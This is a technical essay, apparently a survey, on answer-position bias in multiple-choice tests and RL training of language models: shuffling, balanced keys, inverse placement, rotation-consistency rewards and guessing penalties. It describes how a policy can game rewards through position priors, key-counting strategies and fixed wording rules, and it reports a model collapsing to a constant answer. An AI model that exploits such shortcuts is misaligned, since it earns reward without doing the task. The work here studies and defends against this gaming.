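Failing to detect a change in accuracy when the options are reordered doesn't show that a model is immune to answer position. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of reasoning models on the American law school admission test, sets out a suitable way to test for immunity. It shuffles the options and tests whether each model's accuracy on the same questions stays within 2 percentage points of what it was before.

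### Order effects without a favorite letter

A model's preference for certain letters does not explain all the effects of reordering the options. Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, studied models that choose an option without writing anything first. On MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark with ten options per question, shuffling the options once changed 44.4% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 27.7% of GPT-6 Luna's. GPT-6 Luna gives the same answer when a request is repeated, so the new order caused the changes in its answers.

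The flip rate rose with the number of options. When Qwen3-8B sorted bank customers' messages by purpose, shuffling the options changed 4.7% of its answers with two options and 17.0% with twenty. The flip rate also rose with the model's uncertainty, which Huang and colleagues measured by having it judge each option alone, so that order could not matter. With twenty options, shuffling changed more than a third of the answers when the model gave its top option a probability below 80%, and 7% when it gave that option at least 99.9%.

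They then tested what causes the changes. For each twenty-option question, they identified the three options that the model rated highest when it judged each option alone. In one experiment they rearranged only those three, and in another only the other seventeen, leaving the top three with their original positions and letters. Rearranging the top three changed 14.0% of Qwen3-8B's answers, and rearranging the other seventeen changed 15.3%, although the model gave those seventeen almost no chance of being right. For Gemma 4 12B, the figures were 7.2% and 6.0%.

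A preference for particular letters or places cannot explain the second result, because the candidates had not moved. PriDe's fixed correction for each letter would not remove this effect. Averaging Qwen3-8B's answers over all rotations still left a flip rate of 24.7% on MMLU-Pro. In training, the order of the options can therefore determine whether an unsure policy earns the reward, even if the answer key is balanced and the policy has no favorite letter. This is one argument for rewarding agreement across orderings.

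### Reward models

Some developers still score answers with reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences. Unlike a program that compares a letter with a key, these models have biases of their own. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models by giving them questions with their options and having them score the possible answers. The researchers moved the correct answer from A to D and counted how often it got the highest score in each position.

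All five showed position bias. The oldest, based on a model called DeBERTa, favored the last option, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 27.7 points across positions. The other four favored the first option over the last. Their accuracy varied by 7.6 to 17.2 points on the same problems, but by only 0.8 to 5.3 points on MMLU.

The bias also appeared when Fein and colleagues listed the options without letters, in an ordinary sentence with commas between them. On the mathematics problems, the accuracy of Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models, differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct answer was listed first or last.

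The researchers tried to remove the bias by deleting the directions in a model's internal activity that encode position. This cut the DeBERTa model's variation on the mathematics problems from 27.7 to 4.3 points but did not change Skywork-Llama-8B's. A developer who adds a reward model's score to a verifiable reward may therefore reward the policy for choosing certain answer positions, even if the answer key is balanced across positions.

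### Questions written by models

Developers increasingly use language models to write questions, and those models put the correct answers in predictable places. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten language models write questions on five school subjects and on news articles, and had five models that can process images write questions about pictures. Llama models mostly put the correct answer at A, Qwen and DeepSeek models favoured B, and Gemini models favoured B and C. Almost all the models used D too rarely.

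Llama-3.1-8B put the correct answer at A in 47.9% of its questions, so always answering A would earn almost twice the reward of random guessing. The imbalance varies by subject. Tang and colleagues measure it by adding up how far each letter's share of correct answers is from 25%. For the history questions written by Llama-3.2-3B, the total is 1.11, which means a single letter holds about 80% of the correct answers. A policy that learned to recognize history questions could earn an average reward of about 0.80 on them by always choosing that letter.

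The bias was worse without labels. When the models wrote four options without letters, nine of the ten put the correct one first significantly more often than they did with letters. DeepSeek-Reasoner did so 55.2% of the time, up from 28.5%.

The position of the correct answer seems to be partly determined before a model writes the options. Tang and colleagues could predict the position better than chance from the model's internal activity while it was still writing the question stem. By altering that activity in Llama-3.2-3B, they moved up to 22% of the correct answers from A to B, compared with 8–10% for random alterations of the same size. Some of these alterations also changed the question or made the answer wrong.

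Models spread the correct answers more evenly over the letters when instructed to. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 3 Pro came close to an even spread on the news and picture questions, but smaller models still had difficulty. Some models, including Llama models, favor the first option when they answer questions and also tend to put the correct answer there when they write them. If a developer trains one Llama model on questions written by another, the model may therefore start out favoring the letter that is most often correct.

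## How should correct answers be placed?

People and language models both put correct answers in predictable positions when they write questions, so a designer usually has to move them. One method is to give every letter exactly the same number of correct answers, but in some settings this reveals answers.

### The placement game

Answer placement is a game of hide-and-seek between the designer and a policy that guesses. Suppose the designer puts the correct option at position *i* with probability $q_i$, and a policy that ignores the question picks position *i* with probability $p_i$. If the two choices are independent, the policy's chance of being right, its hit rate, is

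$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i q_i$$

When the designer uses all *n* positions equally often, every $q_i$ is 1/*n*, and the sum becomes

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i = \frac{1}{n}$$

because the $p_i$ add up to 1. The policy can always pick A, alternate between B and D, or roll a die, and its hit rate stays the same.

Uniform placement is the only placement that holds every blind policy to a hit rate of 1/*n*. The probabilities $q_i$ that the correct answer is in position $i$ add up to 1, so their average is 1/*n*. If they are unequal, the largest is above 1/*n*, and a policy that learns to always pick that position has a hit rate equal to that $q_i$.

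The proof requires the two choices to be independent. Each position must have a 1/*n* probability of holding the correct answer given everything in the policy's input, including the stem, the wording of the options and the answers to any other items in the prompt. A data set could have a quarter of its correct answers under each letter and still fail this condition, for instance if the history answers were mostly at A and the physics answers mostly at C.

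### Where people hide answers

The research on human tests began when Yigal Attali, a student of Bar-Hillel's who worked at Israel's national testing institute, suspected that examinees with no idea of the answer tend to choose the middle options (Bar-Hillel, 2019, *Why Didn't I See It Earlier?*). The data supported his suspicion and also showed that question writers tend to put the correct answer in the middle.

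*Guess Where* (Attali and Bar-Hillel, 2001) reports that in isolated questions, test makers and test takers both preferred middle positions to the first and last by up to 3 or 4 to 1. If an item writer placed correct answers in four-option questions at a 3 to 1 ratio, B and C would each be correct 37.5% of the time, and a policy could earn an average of 0.375 per item by always answering B.

The preference was weaker in real tests. In a typical four-option test, about 55% of wrong answers were at B or C, compared with the 50% expected if they were spread evenly. The preference still made questions with the correct answer in the middle easier and worse at separating strong examinees from weak ones.

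Bar-Hillel's explanation is that people hiding something avoid conspicuous places, such as the two ends of a list. However, the position of the options also affects how examinees answer. In *Position of Correct Option and Distractors Impacts Responses to Multiple-Choice Items*, Dartnell, Toledo and colleagues moved the options in a Chilean national test with 195,715 examinees and found small but systematic effects. Five-option items were slightly easier with the correct answer at A than at E, and the positions of the distractors mattered too.

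Language models that write questions favor different positions for the correct answer. The Llama models, for example, prefer A. When a training set combines several sources, a policy that can recognize a source by its style can learn where that source usually puts its answers.

### How balanced keys leak

Professional test makers knew that item writers favor certain positions, so they balanced the answer key. In *Seek Whence*, Bar-Hillel and Attali (2002) describe the rules that the Israeli institute used in secret until 1999. In a section of 25 four-option questions, each letter had to be correct between four and nine times, no letter could be correct more than three times in a row, and no letter could be missing from about a dozen consecutive questions. Another rule required a few short runs. Only about 17% of random keys satisfy all these rules. Of 38 textbooks and other sources that discussed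 balancing, 37 recommended it.

The makers of the SAT, the American college admission test, did not publish their rules for placing correct answers, so Bar-Hillel and Attali looked for signs of them in ten published tests with 1,280 questions. Random placement would have produced about seven runs of four or more correct answers in the same position, but the tests had none. In the five-option sections, the correct answer was in the same position as the one before it 16% of the time, instead of the 20% expected by chance. All 30 of the short sections used every position at least once, which had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening randomly.

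An examinee can exploit such a key with what Bar-Hillel and Attali call the Underdog strategy. The examinee answers every question they can, counts how often each letter appears among those answers, and gives the rarest letter for all the remaining questions. The researchers simulated 10,000 examinees at each of nine levels of knowledge. These are some of the results:

| Questions known | Guesses right, long sections | Guesses right, short sections | Gain on the Verbal SAT |
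|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 24% | 10 points |
| 30% | 24% | 27% | 14 points |
| 50% | 25% | 30% | 14 points |
| 70% | 28% | 34% | 16 points |
| 90% | 31% | 38% | 13 points |

Random guesses would be right 20% of the time in the long sections and about 22% in the short ones, where some questions have four options. Examinees who know more guess better because they have more known answers to count, but they also have fewer questions left to guess. The gain is about 50% larger than the estimated effect of coaching on Verbal scores.

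The SAT subtracted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer so that random guessing on a five-option question would gain nothing. A guess that is right 28% of the time, however, gains 0.28 − 0.72/4 = 0.10 points on average. A designer who relies on such a penalty therefore needs to place correct answers so that their positions do not help anyone guess.

The leak is largest when a short section has an exactly balanced key. Suppose eight four-option questions use each letter twice, and an examinee can solve six of them. The two missing letters follow from the count. If they are the same letter, which happens one time in seven, the Underdog strategy gets both remaining questions right. Otherwise it gets exactly one right. The average hit rate on the two questions is

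$$\frac{1}{7}\times 1 + \frac{6}{7}\times\frac{1}{2} \approx 0.57$$

With a random key it would be 0.25, because the other answers carry no information about the next one. A long random key also ends up roughly balanced, but nobody can use that to predict a particular answer. The Israeli institute switched to random keys in 1999 because of this research. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali later presented the test makers' practices as "a case study in irrationality" in *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests*.

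Test makers worried that random answer keys would sometimes produce long runs of the same position, and that examinees would abandon correct answers to break the runs. Bar-Hillel and Attali rearranged two sections of the Israeli entrance test so that the first seven correct answers were all B, and found no sign that examinees avoided B. Kiss and Selei (2017), in *Do streaks matter in multiple-choice tests?*, likewise found no clear effect of such runs on scores. People do expect the position to change when they have no other information. When Bar-Hillel and Attali asked 141 students to guess the position of an answer without showing them any options, only 12 repeated the position of the previous correct answer, compared with about 35 expected by chance.

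Few examinees seem to have exploited balanced keys, although one mathematics professor told the researchers that a version of the strategy had helped him get a perfect score. A policy in training is much more likely to find this strategy.

### When the same leak reaches a model

Exact balance is harmless when each prompt contains only one item, as in most benchmarks and training sets, because the policy has no other answers to count. In a balanced set of 10,000 four-option items, knowing that one answer is C lowers the chance that another is C from 25% to 24.99%. Training would not teach the policy to use this difference, because a reward for answering C makes the policy more likely to answer C next time, while the Underdog strategy would make it less likely to.

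The leak returns when a prompt contains several questions. A policy that reasons in writing can count its own answers. With eight questions and an exactly balanced key, it could reach the hit rate of 0.57 on the last two questions without reading them. Each prompt works like a very short test section, where the Underdog strategy does best.

Worked examples can leak the correct answer's position in the same way. Suppose a designer shows three solved items with answers at A, B and D, and places the tested item's answer at C so that each letter appears once. A policy can learn to choose the missing letter. The designer may balance answer positions across the examples, but must draw the tested item's answer position independently of them.

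Designers have some reason to balance the correct letters across the worked examples. If they draw all positions at random, five examples will have the same correct letter in one prompt out of 256, and less extreme imbalances will be common. Examples can also create new position preferences in a model. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (Goliakova, Renard and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Mina and colleagues in which models favored the last option only when the prompt contained worked examples.

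### Hiding answers where a model seldom looks

A designer who knows which positions a particular model favors can push its hit rate below 1/*n*. *SCOPE* is a method for doing this in tests. It first measures the model's preference with null prompts, which tell the model to choose an option but contain no question, only options made of random letters. Over 1,000 such prompts, the share of times the model picks position *i* becomes $p_i$. The method then places the correct answer of each item at position *i* with probability

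$$q_i = \frac{1/p_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} 1/p_j}$$

Anyone implementing this should take the formula from the paper's proof, since the version in its method section lacks the numerator and gives probabilities that generally do not add up to 1. With the correct version, each product $p_i q_i$ is the same, and the hit rate is

$$H = \frac{n}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} 1/p_j} \le \frac{1}{n}$$

The two sides are equal only if the model has no preference. For a model that picks A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the calculation goes as follows:

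| Position | Model picks it ($p_i$) | $1/p_i$ | Correct answer there ($q_i$) | $p_i q_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 2.50 | 0.12 | 0.048 |
| B | 0.30 | 3.33 | 0.16 | 0.048 |
| C | 0.20 | 5.00 | 0.24 | 0.048 |
| D | 0.10 | 10.00 | 0.48 | 0.048 |

The hit rate is 0.192, compared with 0.25 under uniform placement. But 48% of the correct answers are now at D.

The case for inverse placement rests partly on an experiment that moved every correct answer to the position a model chose least often. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.0% to 53.3%, and three other models lost between 2.0 and 6.1 points. SCOPE attributes these losses to fewer lucky guesses, but that may not explain all of Haiku's loss. If Haiku answered each question either reliably or by guessing blindly among four options, removing every lucky guess would leave its accuracy at 56.0%. The remaining 2.7-point difference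 is small enough to be chance, but it could also mean that position bias changed some of Haiku's answers to questions on which it would otherwise have done better than chance.

The authors also argue that random shuffling is not enough, but their evidence for this is weaker. When they removed the option labels and shuffled the options, four models' scores fell to between 23% and 26%, which they take to be the models' real level of knowledge. One of the four, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had scored 84.9% before these changes. Claude 3 Haiku still scored at least 64.6% when they made only one of the changes. A mistake in scoring the shuffled, unlabeled answers seems a more likely explanation than the models knowing nothing.

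Only uniform placement equalizes the luck of different models, which is SCOPE's stated aim. Inverse placement gives models with more uneven preferences lower hit rates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 0.004. If a model with no preference and a model with Sonnet's preference both knew half the answers and guessed the rest, they would score 62.5% and 50.2%. A hit rate as low as 0.004 also requires putting more than nine-tenths of the correct answers in positions that the model picked less than 5% of the time.

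SCOPE's second component tends to put the distractor most similar to the correct answer far from it, with a weight of $e^d$ at a distance of *d* places. This leaks information even if the correct answers are spread evenly. Suppose the similar pair is at A and B. If A is correct, SCOPE puts the distractor at B only 9% of the time, but if B is correct, it puts the distractor at A 21% of the time. B is therefore the better guess, with a 70% chance of being right. Over all arrangements of four options, a policy that can identify the pair and uses this rule picks the correct member 61% of the time instead of 50%.

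### Why inverse placement fails in training

SCOPE assumes that the model's preference stays fixed, as it does during a test, but in training the policy adapts. The average push on a position has the same form as for any uneven key, $p_i(q_i - H)$. For the policy in the table, this is +0.029 for D, +0.010 for C, −0.010 for B and −0.029 for A. If the designer keeps the same placement, the policy will eventually answer D on every item it cannot solve. Its hit rate on those items will rise from 0.19 to 0.48, nearly twice the rate under uniform placement.

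The designer could measure the preference again before every update. Substituting SCOPE's formula into the average push then gives

$$\frac{1 - n\,p_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} 1/p_j}$$

which is positive for positions that the policy picks less often than 1/*n* and negative for the others. Constant remeasuring would therefore push the policy towards even guessing. Uniform placement has no such effect, so a preference the policy already has can persist. On paper, this makes inverse placement a possible treatment for position bias. But the calculation assumes that null prompts reveal how the policy guesses on real items, and that the preference is the same for every topic and language. Any delay in the measurements also pays the policy for what it has learned since the last one.

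### Placement for tests and for training

For a fixed test that compares models, uniform placement is best because every model then gets the same expected benefit from blind guessing. If each prompt contains one item, the designer can also balance the key exactly, so that each position is correct equally often. A model that always answers C then gets exactly a quarter of four-option items right, whereas a random key would add some luck to its score. The argument against balancing human tests does not apply here, because the model cannot see its answers to the other items. When several items share a prompt, the designer should draw the position of each correct answer independently.

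Inverse placement has a narrower use as a stress test for a single model with fixed parameters. It shows how much the model's score depends on correct answers being in the positions it tends to choose. The resulting answer key is specific to that model and would be a poor choice for testing any other.

Training calls for uniform placement with a new, independent draw each time an item appears, because the policy's preferences change along the way.

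### Shuffling in practice

Answer options should be reshuffled in every epoch, meaning each pass through the data, because a single saved shuffle is likely to leave a small position prior. In a set of 1,200 four-option items, the share of correct answers under a given letter has a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points after one shuffle. Reshuffling every epoch removes this prior and also keeps the policy from memorizing a letter for each stem. The random seed should depend on both the item's number and the epoch. A common programming mistake is to use the item's number alone, which reproduces the same order in every epoch.

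GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the options should stay in the same order for every answer in a group. The program can shuffle them again for the next group.

Rotating the options is a weaker substitute for shuffling them. Goliakova and colleagues distinguish all 24 possible orders of four options from the four cyclic orders, which come from repeatedly moving the last option to the front. Cyclic orders put the correct answer in each position once, which is useful for rewards that compare several orderings. But they keep the same neighbors together, so if an item writer usually puts a filler option right after the correct one, a policy can learn to pick the option before the filler. Also, if a designer rotates an item through its four positions over four epochs, the correct answer appears in each position once, and a policy that remembered the first three positions could work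 out the fourth.

When the program reorders the options, it must also update the answer key. If the correct option of the Moon item moves from C to A, the recorded letter must change to A. The program must also update any worked solution that refers to "option C", or the training data will contradict the reward.

Some options cannot move freely. "All of the above" makes sense only at the end, and "Both A and C" can become false or meaningless when the options it refers to move to other letters. The designer can often reword these options. "All of these answers" works in any position, and "Both A and C" can state the two claims instead of giving their letters. Otherwise, the program can keep "All of the above" last and shuffle the rest.

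Neither solution removes clues in the wording of the options. If "All of the above" is correct in 60% of the items that include it, a policy can earn 0.60 on those items by always choosing it. To remove this advantage, the designer has to drop or rewrite items until the option is correct in about 1/*n* of them. In yes-or-no questions, shuffling the options likewise doesn't help if "yes" is correct 70% of the time, so the designer needs equal numbers of questions with each answer.

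## What does rewarding the same choice under every ordering add?

When the options are shuffled, favoring one position gives a policy no advantage on average, but the policy still earns the reward whenever the correct answer happens to land in that position. A designer can reduce this luck by showing each item in several orders and rewarding the policy for choosing the same option every time.

### The all-rotations rule

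*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of questions about images, introduced a strict version of this idea called CircularEval. A model answers each item with *n* options *n* times. After each attempt, the first option moves to the end of the list, so the correct answer occupies every position once. The model gets credit only if it is right all *n* times.

On a four-option item, a policy that picks letters at random passes with probability $(1/4)^4$, or 1 in 256. With three options the probability is 1 in 27, and with two options it is 1 in 4. A policy that always answers A is right in exactly one rotation, so it never passes.

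A policy that always picks the longest option does much better than one that guesses at random. Reordering doesn't change which option is longest, so if the longest option is correct on a quarter of the items, the policy passes a quarter of them. Picking whichever option comes first alphabetically also passes about one item in four, even though alphabetical order gives no clue to the answer. A blind policy can therefore still expect up to 1/*n*, as under number-right scoring. In training, a policy that guesses at random could raise its reward on those guesses 64-fold by adopting any fixed rule about the wording.

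Models can follow much better rules than alphabetical order. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the options of 11,990 questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges, without the questions themselves. The model chose the correct option in all eight random orderings for 1,419 items (11.8%), when fewer than one would be expected by chance. Ovcharov notes that reordering does nothing about content that is recognisable on its own.

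### What a strict score measures

On MMBench, switching from one attempt to CircularEval cut GPT-4V's score from 85.1% to 74.3%, and that of a weaker model, OpenFlamingo v2, from 36.7% to 2.6%. Newer models also lose points. *TCM-5CEval* (2025) reports that, on a benchmark on traditional Chinese medicine, requiring correct answers in five orderings cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 92.0% to 84.4% on one set of questions, and DeepSeek-R1's from 78.7% to 47.0% on another.

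Lucky guesses cannot explain all of DeepSeek-R1's drop in score. Even if every item had only two options, a model that scores 78.7% by knowing some answers and guessing blindly at the rest would know 57% of them. DeepSeek-R1 must have failed some items on which it usually does better than chance. Under a strict score, such an item counts the same as one the model knows nothing about. A model with an independent 90% chance of being right in each ordering passes all four rotations 66% of the time and all ten rotations only 35% of the time. Some of those failures may have nothing to do with order, since a model that samples its answers can give different answers to the same prompt.

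*MangaUB* (2024), a benchmark on understanding comics, has items with up to seven options and adds a more lenient measure for those with more than four. It gives credit if the model's most common choice across the rotations is correct and not tied with another. An always-A policy still earns nothing, because it picks each option once. But random guessing earns credit more often than when every rotation must be answered correctly. On four-option items, it would do so 19% of the time.

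For evaluation, more attempts may not be worth the extra computation. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) found that models ranked in broadly the same order with one attempt as with all rotations. Measuring how stable the answers are does require several orderings, but not all of them. In tests of ten small models on 17 tasks, Goliakova and colleagues found that the share of items a model gets right under every rotation closely tracks how often its answers change over all possible orderings. Two random orderings predicted those changes much less reliably.

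### Permutation-aware GRPO

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used agreement across orderings as a training reward in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*. Their method handles a four-option item as follows.

1. The program writes the item in five orders: the four rotations ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, and the reverse, DCBA. The reverse order breaks up neighbors that stay together in the rotations.
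2. The policy answers each version eight times, which gives 40 answers.
3. The program translates each letter back into the option it stood for. If the policy answers B to the second version of the Moon item, it has chosen the original option C.
4. Each answer earns +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong.
5. The program finds the most common choice among the 40 answers. Every answer that matches it earns another +1, and every other answer gets −1. If two options tie for first place, all 40 answers get −1.
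6. The program computes the GRPO advantages over all 40 answers together, instead of separately for each version.

Small terms for length and format also enter the reward, but the calculations below leave them out.

The last step matters most for a policy that always answers A. Under standard GRPO, its eight answers to each version are all right or all wrong, so it learns nothing. Pooling the 40 answers allows comparison across versions. If A is correct in one of the five versions and only correctness counts, the eight right answers get an advantage of +2 and the other 32 get −0.5, so the policy learns to answer A in that version and avoid it in the others.

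### What each strategy earns

The average rewards on four-option items with a balanced key are:

| Strategy | One ordering, 1 or 0 | All four rotations, 1 or 0 | Permutation-aware reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random letter each time | 0.25 | 0.004 | about −0.9 |
| Always A | 0.25 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Same wrong option every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed rule about content, right on a quarter of items | 0.25 | 0.25 | +0.5 |
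| Correct option every time | 1 | 1 | +2 |

The figure for always answering A has two parts. The policy is right a quarter of the time, so the correctness reward averages −0.5. Over the five orderings, the letter A stands for option D twice and for each of the other options once. D is therefore the most common choice, and because two-fifths of the answers match it, the consistency reward averages −0.2.

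With only the four rotations, all four options would tie and the total would be −1.5. Adding the reverse ordering cuts the penalty for always choosing the same letter by more than half, which makes that strategy score slightly better than random guessing.

Both strategies earn less than choosing the same wrong option every time, which earns 0. A fixed rule about content, such as always picking the longest option, earns +0.5. Under this reward, a policy no longer gains by favoring a position, but one that doesn't know the answer still gains by choosing the same option under every ordering.

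### When the majority is wrong

The two rewards can also cancel out. Suppose 24 of the 40 answers to the Moon item choose option A, that the Moon does not rotate, and the other 16 choose C, which is correct. Each wrong answer gets −1 for correctness and +1 for agreeing with the majority, while each right answer gets +1 and −1, so all 40 total rewards are 0. The policy then learns nothing about the Moon, and any differences in length or format determine the whole update. With the correctness reward alone, C would have had an advantage of +1.22.

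More generally, if the consistency reward has weight *λ*, a correct answer in the minority earns $1-\lambda$ and a wrong answer in the majority earns $\lambda-1$. The correct answer gets the higher reward only if *λ* is below 1. If *λ* is 2, the update would push the policy toward the wrong answer as strongly as the correctness reward alone pushes it toward the right one.

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues tried weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 and chose 1. A weight of 2 lowered accuracy on all three of their multiple-choice benchmarks, but by at most 1.5 points. The drop may have been small because the majority answer was already right on most of their training items, though they don't report how often it was right. On harder items, a weight below 1 is safer.

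Experiments without an answer key show the effect of rewarding agreement alone. A program samples several answers to each question and rewards those that match the majority. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that agreement rose much faster under this reward than in training with true answers, without a matching improvement in accuracy. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to give 0 as its final answer to science problems regardless of their content. It received the full reward even when its written reasoning contained the correct answer.

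More varied sampling may not fix this. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that exploration which treats all answers alike keeps the order of their probabilities. It can therefore keep the right answer from disappearing, but it cannot make it more likely than a wrong answer that starts out more likely.

### How much the consistency reward adds

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues trained three models on items where a Llama model had changed its answer when the order of the options changed. They tested the models on seven benchmarks. Three have four-option questions: GPQA (graduate-level science), ARC-Challenge (school science) and TinyMMLU (100 questions from MMLU). The other four ask the model to judge which of two responses is better.

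On the four-option benchmarks they measured consistency as the share of all 24 orderings in which the model made its most common choice. Random guessing would score about 35% on this measure, so Llama's 40.0% on GPQA before training was close to the bottom. The results were as follows:

| Model | Benchmark | Before training | Plain GRPO | Permutation-aware GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPQA | 40.0% | 55.6% | 57.2% |
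| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Challenge | 82.5% | 92.1% | 92.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TinyMMLU | 68.9% | 77.9% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA | 48.2% | 63.2% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | ARC-Challenge | 94.7% | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | TinyMMLU | 79.6% | 83.7% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | GPQA | 59.9% | 74.3% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | ARC-Challenge | 97.2% | 98.1% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | TinyMMLU | 86.0% | 91.4% | 91.8% |

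Plain GRPO raised consistency by 8.5 points on average, and the full method added another 2.5. On the judging benchmarks, plain GRPO raised it by an average of 23 points, and the full method added another 4. The full method was more consistent than plain GRPO in all 21 comparisons and more accurate in 19, but most of the gain came from plain GRPO. Plain GRPO also trained on the reordered prompts but treated each one as a separate question, so its gains already include whatever the policy learned from seeing several orders.

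Llama's consistency on GPQA rose by 17 points over the whole training, but its accuracy rose only from 27.3% to 32.1%. The model mostly became more consistent in choosing wrong answers. Plain GRPO had much the same effect, so the consistency reward is not the main cause.

The researchers tested the two parts of the method separately by adding each one alone to plain GRPO for Llama. On GPQA, the consistency reward raised consistency from 55.6% to 56.4%, and the pooled advantage raised it to 57.1%, almost as high as both together. On TinyMMLU, consistency was 78.8% with the consistency reward, 79.4% with the pooled advantage and 81.9% with both. The consistency reward alone lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 89.0% to 87.8%, while the pooled advantage alone raised it to 89.7%. The pooled advantage, which never rewards agreement on a wrong answer, is probably the better starting point for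 a designer who wants only one of the two.

The trained model also remained sensitive to changes that were absent from its training, where the labels always ran from A to D down the page. Moving only the labels, or moving the options together with their labels, lowered Llama's accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 89.3% to about 81%.

### Paying only for correct agreement

A reward can require the same choice under every ordering without rewarding choices that are consistently wrong. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to judge pairs of responses and gave a reward of 1 only if the verdict was correct in both orders. Under this rule, always choosing the first response earns nothing, random guessing earns 0.25 on average, and choosing by a fixed content-based rule that is right for half the pairs earns 0.5 on average.

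Their experiment separates seeing both orders from having to be right in both. For an 8-billion-parameter model on one benchmark, the results were:

| Training | Correct in one order | Correct in both orders | Verdict changes with order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random order per pair | 58.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Both orders, separate rewards | 59.2% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Both orders, reward only if both correct | 58.4% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

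The joint reward made the judge more consistent but left its ordinary accuracy about the same. On a second, smaller benchmark, both steps raised the share correct in both orders, from 36.6% to 42.0% and then to 45.4%. A judge that scores each response separately, and so never sees an order, brought an even larger gain. It scored the better response higher in 53.8% of the pairs on the first benchmark.

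A joint reward becomes harder to earn as the number of orderings grows. If a policy is right half the time in each ordering, independently of the others, it passes two orderings a quarter of the time and four orderings one time in sixteen. A group of eight attempts then contains at least one success 90% of the time with two orderings, but 40% of the time with four. In the other groups every attempt earns 0, so they give GRPO no learning signal.

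### The cost of several orderings

With eight answers per ordering, five orderings require 40 answers per item instead of eight. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues also tried all 24 orderings, which requires 192. Going from five orderings to 24 raised majority-vote accuracy on TinyMMLU from 75% to 77%, a difference of two questions, for nearly five times the computation. They did not test whether using five times as many different items, with one ordering each, would have helped more than using five orderings per item.

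*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes less compute. The policy reasons and answers once, then answers again from the same reasoning after the options are shuffled. The second answer requires only a new letter, so training took only 24% longer than with plain GRPO. On one video benchmark, the share of questions on which the policy chose the same option after the shuffle rose from 49.8% with plain GRPO to 74.6%. Average accuracy over three video benchmarks rose from 61.5% to 63.7%.

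Part of that gain probably comes from how the model words its conclusions. Before reinforcement learning, the model often ended its reasoning by naming a letter, which stood for a different option after the options were shuffled.

This method rewards guessing generously. On top of the usual point for a correct first answer, the policy gets 1 if both answers are right, 0.9 if exactly one is right, and 0.3 if it picks the same wrong option twice. Random picks among four options average 0.46 from this bonus and 0.71 in total, which is 35% of the 2 points that sound reasoning would get. With the usual point alone, the share would be 25%. The researchers found that 0.3 for a repeated error gave better accuracy than 0 or 0.5, but only on a single benchmark.

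The method that needs the least compute is to reshuffle the options in every epoch and reward each answer by itself, which requires no extra answers. *WildSci* (2026) did this when training models on science questions with GRPO. *Maya a1* (2026) measured the benefit of reshuffling in supervised training of a small model that picks an option without writing any text. Before training, reordering the options changed about 26% of its answers. Training on 2,818 examples with the options in a fixed order cut this to 11.4%, and training on the same examples with reshuffled options cut it to 7.2%. Here too, most of the improvement came from learning the task.

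These methods have less to fix when a model's answers are already stable, so a designer should measure how often reordering the options changes the policy's answers before spending compute on extra orderings.

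## What penalty makes a blind guess worth nothing?

Even with uniform placement, a blind guess on a four-option item is worth 0.25 points on average. Subtracting points for wrong answers can remove that gain. Examiners have done this for about a century and have debated the practice for most of that time.

### Deriving formula scoring

The classical penalty assumes that an examinee either knows the answer or picks at random among all *n* options. Every wrong answer is then a failed guess. Because a blind guess fails *n* − 1 times for every time it succeeds, *W* wrong answers suggest about *W*/(*n* − 1) lucky ones. Formula scoring subtracts that number from the number right, *R*:

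$$S = R - \frac{W}{n-1}$$

Omitted items leave the score unchanged. Suppose a student knows 60 of 100 four-option items and guesses blindly on the other 40. On average 10 guesses succeed and 30 fail, so the student gets 70 right. The corrected score is 70 − 30/3 = 60, the number the student knew.

Kanzow and colleagues trace the rule to a 1924 paper by Holzinger. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (Frary, 1988) recounts that many educators thought multiple-choice scores were too high because the same people scored lower on short-answer tests. The formula brought the two sets of scores closer together.

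The penalty depends on the number of options: a full point with two, a third of a point with four and a ninth with ten. A training set that mixes formats therefore needs a penalty matched to each item's number of options. If a designer subtracted a third of a point for every wrong answer, a blind guess would gain 0.33 points on average on a yes-or-no question and lose 0.17 on an eight-option one.

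Examiners have used many other rules. Kanzow and colleagues found 21, under which a blind guess on a five-option item earns from −2.2 to +0.84 points on average. The most generous, called "fair penalty", gives 0.8 points for a wrong answer.

One common variant gives 1/*n* of a point for each omission and nothing for an error. If *O* is the number of omissions and *N* the number of items, its score is

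$$R + \frac{O}{n} = \frac{n-1}{n}\,S + \frac{N}{n}$$

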